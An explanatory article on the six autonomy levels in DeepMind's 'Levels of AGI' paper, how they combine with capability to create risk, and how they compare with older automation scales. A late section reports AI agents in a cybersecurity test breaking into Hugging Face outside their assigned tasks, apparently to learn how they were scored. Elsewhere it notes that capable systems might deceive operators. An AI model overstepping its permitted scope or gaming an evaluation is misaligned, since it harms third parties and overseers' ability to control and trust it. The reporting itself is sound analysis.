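# The autonomy levels in Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" paper

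## What are the six autonomy levels?

The autonomy levels are a six-step scale for describing how a person and an AI system divide a task. They run from level 0, where the person works without AI, to level 5, where the AI works by itself. The scale comes from *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and six colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who set out to define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) precisely enough to measure progress toward it. The autonomy scale describes how people use AI systems, whereas most of the paper is about what those systems can do.

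The lead author is Meredith Ringel Morris, who directs DeepMind's research on human-AI interaction. Her coauthors are Allan Dafoe, Clement Farabet, Aleksandra Faust, Noah Fiedel, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Tris Warkentin and Shane Legg, who helped popularize the term AGI. They posted the first version online on 4 November 2023. In July 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, published it as a position paper, which argues a view rather than reporting experiments (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). Morris and her coauthors posted a further revision on 24 September 2025 (Morris and colleagues, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, 2023, revised 2025). The six autonomy definitions are worded the same in that revision as in the early text.

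### The capability grid

Morris (2024), in a summary also called *Levels of AGI*, describes AGI as AI that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. She and her coauthors built a grid with two axes because they did not want a single threshold for AGI.

One axis is generality, or breadth, which has two values. A Narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks. A General system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which require managing one's own thinking, such as learning something new or knowing when to ask for help. The other axis is performance, or depth, which has five levels above "No AI".

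| Performance level | Threshold | A narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer |
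| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English prose only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system reaches a level when it meets the threshold on most tasks, so it can be Competent at short essays and still rate as Emerging overall. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals as Emerging. They marked every higher level of general AI as not yet achieved and did not change those entries in the 2025 revision, so the grid is a poor guide to current models' levels.

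Older commentary calls the fourth level "Virtuoso". Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) first used the new name, "Exceptional AGI", in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explaining in a footnote that they thought "Exceptional" captured the level better. Morris and colleagues adopted the name that September and kept the threshold at the 99th percentile. Legg and Dafoe co-wrote both papers.

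### Why autonomy needs a scale of its own

A system's place on the grid reflects how well it can do a task, regardless of whether anyone lets it do the task alone. "Levels of AGI" deliberately separates the two. It lists six principles for a good definition of AGI, and the fourth is to focus on potential, not deployment. Under this principle, a system that has demonstrated it can perform the required tasks at the required level should count as an AGI, even if no one has released it.

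Using labor as an example, "Levels of AGI" argues for asking whether a system *could* substitute for human workers rather than whether it has. If AGI meant AI that had replaced a certain share of workers, nobody could recognize an AGI until employers had put it to work, which laws, social resistance or safety worries might prevent. A system that diagnoses illness better than 99% of doctors would fail the test in a country that forbids machines to diagnose, even though the ban doesn't affect its skill.

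This departed from some earlier definitions of AGI, which included autonomy. OpenAI's charter, one of nine definitions that Morris and colleagues examine, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2007 book that helped establish the term went further, defining an AGI as having "autonomous self-control" (quoted in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Morris and colleagues conclude that AGI is "not necessarily synonymous with autonomy". On their account, a very capable system that does nothing until someone asks it a question can still be an AGI.

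"Levels of AGI" leaves how a system is used out of its definition of AGI, but use matters a good deal in practice. For example, the paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people can, but suggests that it may perform only at the Competent level in ordinary use, because most users find it hard to write prompts that bring out its best work. The autonomy scale describes the arrangement between a system and the person using it. Greater capability "unlocks" more of these arrangements, but designers and users still choose among them.

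### From tool to agent

Each level is named for a role that an AI can play toward a person, so Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of ways to evaluate agents, classify the scale as one centered on the AI's role in the interaction. Morris and colleagues define each level in a single line. These definitions do not state who sets the goal, who starts the exchange and who does the work, but they imply most of the answers.

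| Autonomy level | The paper's definition, in brief | Sets the goal | Starts the exchange | Does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | "human does everything" | Person | No exchange | Person |
| 1. AI as a Tool | The person keeps full control and has the AI automate "mundane sub-tasks" | Person | Person | Person, except for routine pieces |
| 2. AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantial part in the work, "but only when invoked by a human" | Person | Person | AI does a large part on request |
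| 3. AI as a Collaborator | A "co-equal" partnership in which the two work out goals and tasks together | Both | Either | Both |
| 4. AI as an Expert | The AI "drives interaction"; the person guides it, comments on its work or does subtasks | Not stated | AI | Mostly AI |
| 5. AI as an Agent | "fully autonomous AI" | Not stated | AI | AI |

**Level 0** can involve computers and a great deal of automation, as long as none of it is AI. The paper's examples include sketching with pencil on paper, typing in a text editor and drawing in a paint program. Its capability grid also lists a compiler, the software that turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, as "No AI".

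At **Level 1**, the person starts handing small parts of a job to AI. The examples are looking something up with a search engine, revising a text with a grammar checker and reading a sign with a translation app. For a tourist looking for the station, reading the sign is a minor step and the app is plainly a tool. But if the task is just to read the sign, the app does nearly all of it. "Levels of AGI" gives no rule for deciding how large a task is, so the same software can move up or down the scale depending on how the task is defined.

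At **level 2**, the AI does a substantial part of the work, but the person still decides what they want and has to ask for it. "Levels of AGI" gives the examples of a language model that summarizes a set of documents and another that writes code to speed up a programmer's work. Someone who relies on the summary may never open the documents, which is a different kind of dependence from using software to correct punctuation.

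The paper's third example of a Consultant is a sophisticated recommender system through which a person gets most of their entertainment. This example fits the definition badly, because a Consultant acts "only when invoked" and people seldom invoke a recommender deliberately. They open an app and the suggestions are already there, and on many services the next video starts unless they stop it. Counting the opening of the app as invocation seems too loose, since almost anything a person turns on would then qualify. The recommender has a substantive role, but it also initiates much of the interaction, which the definition leaves to the human.

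**Level 3** is the first level at which the AI helps set the goals. The person and the AI work as equals and decide together what to do and who does it. "Levels of AGI" gives the examples of training as a chess player by playing against a chess AI and analyzing games with it, and socializing for fun with AI-generated characters. Socializing with characters fits this level reasonably well, since either side of a conversation can change the subject. Chess training fits less well, because a typical chess engine plays far better than its student but has no say in whether they practice openings or endgames.

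At **Level 4**, called "Expert", the AI leads, and a person gives it guidance and feedback or does subtasks for it. This reverses level 1, where the person is in charge and the AI does subtasks. The name can be confusing because "Expert" is also a performance level in the capability grid. An AI such as Grammarly can perform at the Expert level and still be used as a tool.

"Levels of AGI" gives the use of AI to advance scientific discovery, such as in protein folding, as an example of level 4. That entry doesn't name a system, but the paper's capability grid includes AlphaFold. The paper describes AlphaFold as performing one task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, the protein's building blocks. A scientist who uses AlphaFold picks the protein, submits the sequence and decides what to do with the answer. By the paper's definitions, that looks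 like a consultation, which is level 2. As with the recommender, this is a mismatch within the table, not a finding by the scale's critics.

The most likely explanation is that "expert" can mean both a source whose answers people trust and a system that drives the interaction. AlphaFold fits the first meaning. Scientists defer to it on protein structure because, according to "Levels of AGI", it outperforms the world's best specialists. But level 4 is defined by who drives the interaction, and scientists can defer to AlphaFold's answers while still asking every question themselves. A clearer example would be a system that chose which proteins to study, designed the experiments and sent laboratory staff a list of samples to prepare.

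At **Level 5**, the person no longer has a regular part in the work. This level has the shortest definition and only one example, autonomous personal assistants, which the authors marked "not yet unlocked" in 2023 and again in 2025. Morris and colleagues add that they assume the AI is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend, without continuous oversight, and that it "knows when to consult humans".

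It is less clear whether a fully autonomous AI would choose its own goals. A personal assistant presumably serves its owner, so the owner would set goals such as booking flights and paying bills, and the AI would decide how to achieve them. An AI that chose its own goals would also be "fully autonomous" in ordinary English, and would be much more worrying. The requirement that the AI be aligned suggests the first reading, but "Levels of AGI" does not make this distinction explicitly.

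Software called an "agent" can fall below level 5, even though the scale uses that word for level 5. Companies now apply the term to many kinds of software that can take actions. In a note on their copy of the scale, Lassiter and Bent point out that level 5 departs from the term's historical meaning and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. For example, a coding agent that writes a program on request and waits for approval before running it would be at level 2 or 3.

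### The case for "No AI"

Lassiter and Bent reproduce only levels 1 to 5 of the scale, leaving out level 0, "No AI". The omission is natural for a survey of agents, but Morris and colleagues take care to defend this level. They argue that people may have good reason to choose it even when very capable systems are available, and they name four: education, enjoyment, assessment and safety.

"Levels of AGI" gives the example of a future in which fully self-driving cars are everywhere. Learners would still need a car without automation to be taught to drive, examiners would need one to test applicants for a license, and enthusiasts would want one for pleasure. A human would also have to take the wheel when a technical failure or extreme weather made the car's sensors unreliable.

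Some of these reasons are more lasting than others. The first three would hold however good the car became, because the human effort is the point. The safety reason depends on the machine's shortcomings, so better sensors would weaken it. It also depends on the education reason, because a driver who is to take over in a snowstorm must have learned to drive by hand and, presumably, kept in practice.

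This example involves three scales whose numbers are easy to confuse. A fully self-driving car is "Level 5" on the car industry's scale of driving automation. In the capability grid, Morris and colleagues would probably place it at level 4 or 5 of Narrow AI. In the early version, they leaned toward level 5, Superhuman, because they suspected that the public would not accept such cars as safe at any lower level. A candidate who drives manually in a driving test is working at autonomy level 0, regardless of what other cars on the road can do.

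"Levels of AGI" extends the argument to AGI itself. A developer might build an AGI and decide not to let it run autonomously, or might allow it different levels of autonomy in different circumstances. A school, for instance, could ban a model from exams, let pupils check their grammar with it in coursework, and have it summarize the term's reading for teachers.

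## How do capability and autonomy combine to create risk?

According to Morris and colleagues, capability is a precondition for AI risk, but how people use a system has a large effect on what goes wrong. A model that could write persuasive propaganda does little harm to someone who uses it only to check spelling. For each autonomy level, the paper's table therefore lists the capability at which the level becomes workable and examples of the risks it introduces.

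### What capability unlocks

A capability level "unlocks" an autonomy level when it makes that level possible or likely "to be successfully deployed and adopted". This is a forecast about what will work. A company can still leave a weak system to run unattended, though the forecast implies that the results will probably disappoint.

| Autonomy level | Possible with | Likely with | Risks listed |
|---|---|---|---|
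| 0. No AI | n/a | n/a | Existing risks only |
| 1. AI as a Tool | Emerging Narrow AI | Competent Narrow AI | De-skilling; disruption of established industries |
| 2. AI as a Consultant | Competent Narrow AI | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Over-trust; radicalization; targeted manipulation |
| 3. AI as a Collaborator | Emerging AGI | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI | Anthropomorphization; rapid societal change |
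| 4. AI as an Expert | Exceptional Narrow AI | Expert AGI | Societal-scale ennui; mass labor displacement; decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5. AI as an Agent | No entry | Exceptional AGI or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning Superhuman general AI | Misalignment; concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues present these entries as predictions but don't assign probabilities to "possible" or "likely". The last row is the oddest because it has no "possible" entry, which leaves open whether an Expert AGI could sometimes work on its own, and because it includes no narrow systems. Yet the paper would class a fully self-driving car as Narrow AI, and a car that drives across town with nobody at the wheel seems about as autonomous as an AI personal assistant that books a trip.

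Designers and users have to balance safety against other considerations when they choose an autonomy level. The best choice may be well below the highest level the system's capabilities would allow.

Narrow systems generally need higher performance than general ones to unlock the same autonomy level. For example, the Consultant level is likely with an Expert Narrow AI but needs only an Emerging AGI. This is because a narrow system's rating covers only its one job, whereas Morris and colleagues suggest that an Emerging AGI might perform at the Competent or even the Expert level on some tasks. People who consult it about those tasks get better help than they would expect from its overall rating.

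The same unevenness also burdens users, who have to know which tasks the system is good at. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure this unevenness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they subtract the human average *μ* from the model's score *x* and divide by the standard deviation of human scores *σ*, giving *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*. They cap extreme values, then take the standard deviation of the *z* scores across tasks as a "jaggedness index". The index is zero for a model with the same *z* score on every task.

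In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average human expert in mathematics and 1.02 below the human average in visual reasoning, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above those averages, and its index was lower, at 0.91. Two tasks can illustrate the method but are too few to rate a model. If results like Gemini 2.5 Pro's held more broadly, they would count as Expert in mathematics and fall short of Competent in visual reasoning. A model like that could give sound advice as a consultant on mathematical questions but poor advice on visual ones.

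Morris and colleagues think that levels 3 to 5 may work well only if the AI performs well and also has strong metacognitive abilities, such as learning when to ask a person for help and modeling what people think. At levels 1 and 2, the person decides when to use the AI, but from level 3 upward the AI helps decide when the person is needed, so it has to recognize when a task is beyond it. Part of this is calibration, the ability to predict how well it will do and to judge afterwards how well it did.

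This requirement fits poorly with the table, which lists Expert Narrow AI as likely to unlock level 3. The paper includes metacognitive tasks in its definition of a *general* system, so a narrow system may lack these abilities. For example, a chess engine can play at the Expert level or above without being able to tell that its student is confused.

### One system at three autonomy levels

Suppose a company builds a household budgeting app on an Emerging AGI. According to the table, the app is likely to work as a Consultant and might work as a Collaborator. The Tool row lists only narrow systems, but Morris and colleagues expect lower autonomy levels to remain useful as capability grows, so the company could also make the app a Tool.

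As a Collaborator, the app might have a name and a personality, bring up the user's credit-card debt unprompted, and work out a savings plan with them. Of the listed risks, the obvious one is anthropomorphization, or treating the AI as a person. A lonely user might come to see the app as a friend and take its advice for that reason.

If the designer lowers the app's autonomy to the Consultant level, the app analyzes a year's spending when the user asks. The user is less likely to get attached to it, but might accept a wrong total (over-trust), or the company might slant the analysis to promote its own loans (targeted manipulation). At the Tool level, the app only sorts purchases into categories, but the user could still get out of the habit of tracking their spending (de-skilling).

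It is unclear whether moving to a lower autonomy level replaces one set of risks with another or only removes the risks added by the higher levels. "Levels of AGI" describes risks as "introduced" at each level, which suggests that they accumulate. That also seems more plausible, since a Collaborator that plans the whole budget would weaken a user's skill with money at least as much as a Tool would. If risks do accumulate, moving from Collaborator to Tool greatly reduces the risks of attachment and over-trust but leaves the risk of de-skilling.

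Capability affects how often the system is wrong, and autonomy affects how much depends on an error before a person checks it. The underlying model is equally error-prone in all three versions, but a mistake in the Tool means a restaurant bill is filed under groceries, while a mistake in the Collaborator could distort a year of saving.

### The risks of each level

Most entries in the risk column are only a few words long. Morris and colleagues give over-reliance as an example of de-skilling, and parasocial relationships (one-sided attachments) as an example of anthropomorphization. They don't explain how the other risks in the table arise, so most of the explanations below come from other work or from inference.

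At level 1, de-skilling happens because people who rely on a tool stop practicing what it does for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on designing agents, lists de-skilling among the harms that develop gradually, unlike a scam or a leak of private information. *Levels of AGI* doesn't explain the disruption of industries, but one likely cause is that people use free tools, such as translation apps, for small jobs they once paid a professional to do.

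A Consultant does enough of the work that the user may see only the result, which makes over-trust easy. The risks of radicalization and manipulation seem to come from the paper's example of a recommender system. Lassiter and Bent list recommender systems, targeted advertisements and content moderation algorithms as channels for manipulation. A recommender tuned to hold attention might also lead someone toward increasingly extreme material without anyone intending it.

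Level 3 introduces AI companions, which Lassiter and Bent also use as their example. The other risk at this level, rapid societal change, has no obvious connection with people and AI working as equals. It probably comes from the capability grid, where Morris and colleagues warn that Competent AGI, which is likely to unlock level 3, may bring such change.

At level 4, the AI leads and people assist. Employers may then need fewer of the workers who previously did the leading, which would explain the risk of mass labor displacement. Ennui could follow if people felt that their efforts no longer mattered. The "decline of human exceptionalism" presumably means the loss of a belief that human abilities are special, and whether that is a harm is debatable.

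At level 5, where AI is fully autonomous, a misaligned AI would pursue something other than what people intended, and nobody would be overseeing it closely enough to notice. Full autonomy could also concentrate power. Rulers and companies have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and engineers, who can refuse, but anyone with enough fully autonomous AI could do without them.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) sorts risks differently, into three groups. Some risks are present at every autonomy level because they come from the underlying model, and others grow as autonomy increases. In the third group, more autonomy brings both risks and benefits. This grouping suits over-trust better than assigning it to a single autonomy level, since people can over-trust a grammar checker as well as a fully autonomous assistant.

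### Risk by capability

Morris and colleagues also sort risks by capability alone. Below Expert AGI, they expect risks to come more from what people do with AI, whether by accident or out of malice. Expert AGI should reduce the risk of tasks done incorrectly, but it is likely to displace workers in more industries. Extreme risks, including threats to human survival, are most likely to emerge with Exceptional AGI and ASI. A system that outperforms its operators across many tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. Morris and colleagues also worry that the first country to reach ASI might gain a large military advantage before diplomats could respond.

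The risks listed for capability and autonomy overlap because the levels are linked. Expert AGI is likely to unlock autonomy level 4, and job loss is listed as a risk of both. Misalignment is listed under both Exceptional AGI and autonomy level 5, which Exceptional AGI is likely to unlock.

Morris and colleagues are right that capability and autonomy together reveal more than capability alone, but their table lists risks only by autonomy level. Entries for mismatched combinations of capability and autonomy would be more informative. For example, an ASI that people only consult is at autonomy level 2, where the table lists nothing worse than manipulation and radicalization, but if the system could deceive its operators, it could do so through its answers. An Emerging AGI left to run by itself would have full autonomy without the competence to use it well.

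### Alignment and scale

The paper appears to contradict itself on level 5, because its definition assumes that the AI is aligned, yet the first risk it lists is misalignment. Read strictly, the scale has no level for a misaligned AI running by itself, which is the most dangerous arrangement.

It is more useful to treat level 5 as an arrangement in which an AI works without regular human involvement, and alignment as a condition for that arrangement to succeed. The risk of misalignment is then that someone lets an AI work this way when it isn't aligned. This reading also fits the paper's definition of unlocking, which is about success. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) adopts the levels but renames level 5 "Value-Aligned Agent". That makes the problem worse, because the name implies that the AI already has the property that most needs checking.

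The other difficulty is that half of the twelve listed risks depend on how widely people use AI: disruption of industries, rapid societal change, ennui, mass labor displacement, the decline of human exceptionalism and concentration of power. Millions of offices using level 2 systems might put many more people out of work than one laboratory with a level 4 research system, even if a person starts every exchange in those offices. Higher autonomy probably makes replacing workers cheaper, so the level still matters, but an individual designer can do little about these risks by choosing a lower one.

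### How much autonomy people give AI

Usage data support the claim that capability doesn't determine autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models, including sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

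Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch still lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was steady and did not jump with each new model, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause and that people were giving existing models less autonomy than they could handle. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen, so part of the difference between new and experienced users may be due to which users stay.

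For most users, the arrangement looks like level 2. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model classified the decisions in each session as the user's or Claude's. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, where people presumably give Claude more freedom.

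The same study is indirectly relevant to de-skilling. Sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or better. If people lose knowledge of their own field by relying on agents, they may also get worse at directing them. But the study didn't track anyone's skills over time, so it can't show that this has happened.

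The evidence on over-trust is more direct but still ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Measuring over-trust would require knowing how many harmful requests people approved. Anthropic responded by making a more autonomous mode the default on several plans, after tests in which it matched or outperformed manual review. The developer now chooses the autonomy level for users who never change the setting.

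Autonomy is also only a rough guide to how dangerous an action is. For the February study, Anthropic had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of nearly a million agent actions on scales of 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, whereas retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. These scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulated. But they support the claim that risk depends heavily on the task, which "Levels of AGI" makes in its text but not in its table.

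### Has AI reached level 5?

Morris and colleagues still marked level 5 "not yet unlocked" in September 2025. The best later evidence on unaided work comes from OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents, working without human intervention, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not account for the whole increase.

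Success also varied greatly by type of work, as the unevenness argument predicts. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. A single autonomy level for "OpenAI's agents" would not suit both jobs. A research manager might reasonably let agents monitor training runs alone overnight but have an engineer work alongside them on the serving code.

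These agents had not reached level 5 for research as a whole. In September, OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI was still describing humans as "central to AI development".

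Misalignment appeared before AI reached level 5. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test joined in breaking into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, and OpenAI learned of it only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the AI evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents recognized the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

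These agents did not meet the paper's definition of autonomy level 5, because they were not aligned and did not consult anyone when they should have. But they still worked for days without effective oversight. A company that looked up the risks listed for the highest level it had successfully unlocked would not have found misalignment among them.

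## How do the levels compare with older scales of automation?

Engineers were ranking ways to share work between people and machines 45 years before "Levels of AGI" appeared. Morris and colleagues cite some of this work but call earlier taxonomies "computer-centric" because they measure how much control a designer gives up to the computer. They say their own autonomy levels describe styles of interaction between a person and an AI. They also say they go further by considering how capability makes each style possible and how capability and interaction style together affect risk.

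### Ten levels for undersea robots

The oldest scale that "Levels of AGI" cites comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. These vehicles could search the seabed and recover objects at depths that were dangerous for divers, but nobody yet knew how to build one that could do this work by itself. Designers therefore had to decide which parts of the job to give to a computer and which to leave to the operator.

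Sheridan and Verplank set out ten possible arrangements. The table below paraphrases the best-known wording, a slight revision by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decide and act alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose one and carry it out |
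| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose one and carry it out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Follow the suggestion or ignore it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approve or refuse |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a limited time | Veto it before the time runs out |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Find out what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Ask what happened |
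| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Hope to hear about it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 differ greatly in practice. If the computer proposes cutting a cable while the operator is out of the room, the cable stays intact at level 5, but at level 6 the computer cuts it once the time to object runs out. The original 1978 wording of level 6 was more favorable to the operator, because it had the computer inform the person in plenty of time to stop the action.

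### Rating each part of a task

The ten levels mostly cover choosing an action and carrying it out, and barely cover earlier work such as collecting and interpreting sensor readings. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer rates each function separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

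A hospital heart monitor, for example, takes readings and detects abnormal rhythms automatically but leaves treatment to the staff. An implanted defibrillator automates all four functions, because a patient with a life-threatening rhythm can't wait for a doctor to approve the shock. A single number would put the monitor somewhere mid-scale without showing which functions it automates.

Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for choosing the levels. The main criterion is how automation affects the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation and skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

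### The driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards organization, published its levels of driving automation in 2014. Morris and colleagues credit them with making it easier to discuss policy and progress on self-driving cars, and cite this as a reason for dividing AGI into levels. The driving levels were therefore a model for the capability grid, but they look more like the autonomy scale, which also runs from 0 to 5 and describes how tasks are divided between person and machine.

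At level 0, the person does all the driving. At level 1, the car controls either steering or speed, and at level 2 it controls both, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, such as slow highway traffic, and the person must take over when alerted. A level 4 car also drives itself only under certain conditions, but it can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over. A level 5 car can drive wherever a competent human could.

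The boundary between SAE levels 2 and 3 matters most for safety, because there the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the car. The autonomy levels in "Levels of AGI" have no equivalent boundary. Unlike SAE's levels, they also don't explicitly limit the conditions under which a rating holds.

### Are the older scales computer-centered?

The criticism is only partly fair. Levels 5 to 9 of the 1978 scale differ mainly in what the person may stop or find out, and Sheridan and Verplank specify this more exactly than "Levels of AGI" does. Morris and colleagues define a Collaborator without saying whether either partner can overrule the other, and an Expert without saying whether the person can stop the AI.

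The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by advisers to the US Department of Defense, harshly criticizes the use of levels but calls the 1978 scale "a taxonomy of human-machine collaboration" that provided words for the state of the interaction at any moment in a mission. The advisers objected to later studies that turned such levels into development plans, which they thought paid too much attention to the computer. That criticism therefore applies more to some of the later work based on the scale than to the scale itself.

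Morris and colleagues have a stronger case on goals. The older scales start from a given task, such as recovering an object from the seabed, and deal with how much the computer should help. None of the ten levels covers a person and a machine working out together what to do, which distinguishes a Collaborator. They also don't cover relationships, such as attachment to an AI companion.

Parasuraman and colleagues had already told designers to consider reliability and the consequences of errors, so "Levels of AGI" is only partly right to claim that it adds capability and risk. It does add a forecast of which general level of capability will make each level of autonomy work. It also considers risks to society, such as mass job loss, whereas the 2000 model deals with the people operating a particular system and the consequences of that system's actions.

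### Human control and automation on two axes

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to any scale, including the ten levels and the driving levels, on which more automation must mean less human control. He admits that he used to repeat this idea in his own textbook. His alternative has separate axes for human control and automation.

Playing the piano combines high human control with low automation. An airbag is highly automated and leaves no time for human control, while a mousetrap is low on both. Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both. For instance, a surgical robot can give surgeons finer control by helping them make precise incisions in hard-to-reach places.

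He also warns against both too much automation and too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor, the manual didn't mention the system, and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can also be deadly, so some aircraft block reverse thrust until the landing gear registers the plane's weight on the ground.

Morris and colleagues call Shneiderman's view compatible with theirs. This is true in one sense, because a very capable AI can still be a tool on their scale. But automation, unlike capability, depends on how much of the task the system actually does. On the autonomy scale, the AI's shares of the work and the control largely rise together, from little of either for a Tool to both for an Agent.

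The levels have no obvious place for a surgical robot that performs the most delicate part of an operation under the surgeon's complete control. Level 2 comes closest, since the AI does substantial work on request, but its definition doesn't specify how much control the person keeps once the AI has started. A single scale can't represent high automation combined with high human control, which is the combination Shneiderman most wants designers to aim for.

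Shneiderman also disagrees directly with "Levels of AGI" about level 3, which the paper calls "AI as a Collaborator." He writes that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners." He hopes designers will drop such language, and he wants them to make human responsibility clear.

### One email assistant on five scales

Suppose an assistant reads a person's email, drafts replies and sends each reply after ten minutes unless the person stops it.

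| Scale | Rating | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 6 | The person can veto each reply | The reading and sorting that come first |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | High on all four functions | Which part of the job to make less automatic | Who decided that the mail needed answering this way |
| SAE levels, by analogy | 2, 3 or 4 | Who has to keep watch, and for which messages | How the two share the writing |
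| Shneiderman | High automation; control depends on the design | The value of a visible outbox and an easy way to stop a reply | How much control counts as high |
| Morris and colleagues | Probably level 4 | The AI leads and the person reacts | The veto |

The veto is the main safeguard here, and only the 1978 scale has a separate level for it. The assistant would drop to level 5 if the company changed it to send only approved replies, and rise to level 7 if it sent replies immediately and listed them afterwards. Even this scale depends on the person being available. Someone who is asleep can't use a ten-minute veto, so overnight the assistant is effectively at level 7 or above.

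The four functions are more useful for redesigning the assistant. A company worried about embarrassing replies could keep the reading, sorting and drafting automatic and require approval only for sending, which would preserve most of the user's time savings.

The driving levels apply only loosely to the assistant. If the person has to check every draft, it resembles a level 2 car. If it can recognize a difficult message and ask the person to take over, it is closer to level 3. If it can also safely leave that message unsent when nobody answers, it is closer to level 4. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the driving levels to AI in a similar way, with a level for systems that decide when to hand back control and a higher one for systems that run continuously but let a person override them.

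On the autonomy scale, the assistant best fits the definition of an Expert (level 4), because it drives the interaction and the person only steps in. It isn't a Consultant, since it answers messages without waiting for a request, and it is hardly a co-equal Collaborator. However, the paper's one example of an Agent (level 5) is an autonomous personal assistant, which is probably how the company would advertise this product. The definitions don't make clear whether removing the veto would move it from level 4 to level 5.

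Unlike the ten levels, the autonomy scale comes with a warning about capability. A company should expect problems if it lets the assistant take the lead when its model falls short of what the table lists for level 4.

### Objections to ladders

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued about these scales for years. A Defense Science Board task force, which thought the military underused autonomy, headed its section on the scales "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". It found that people wrongly took the levels to mean that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission and that each level is harder to build than the one below.

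A drone might fly between waypoints automatically while a person interprets its video, and this division of work can change when the drone lands. The task force recommended deciding who does what for each function, each phase of the mission, and everyone from the vehicle's pilot to the mission commander. It warned that planning around the machine's functions alone produces brittle systems that need extra staff.

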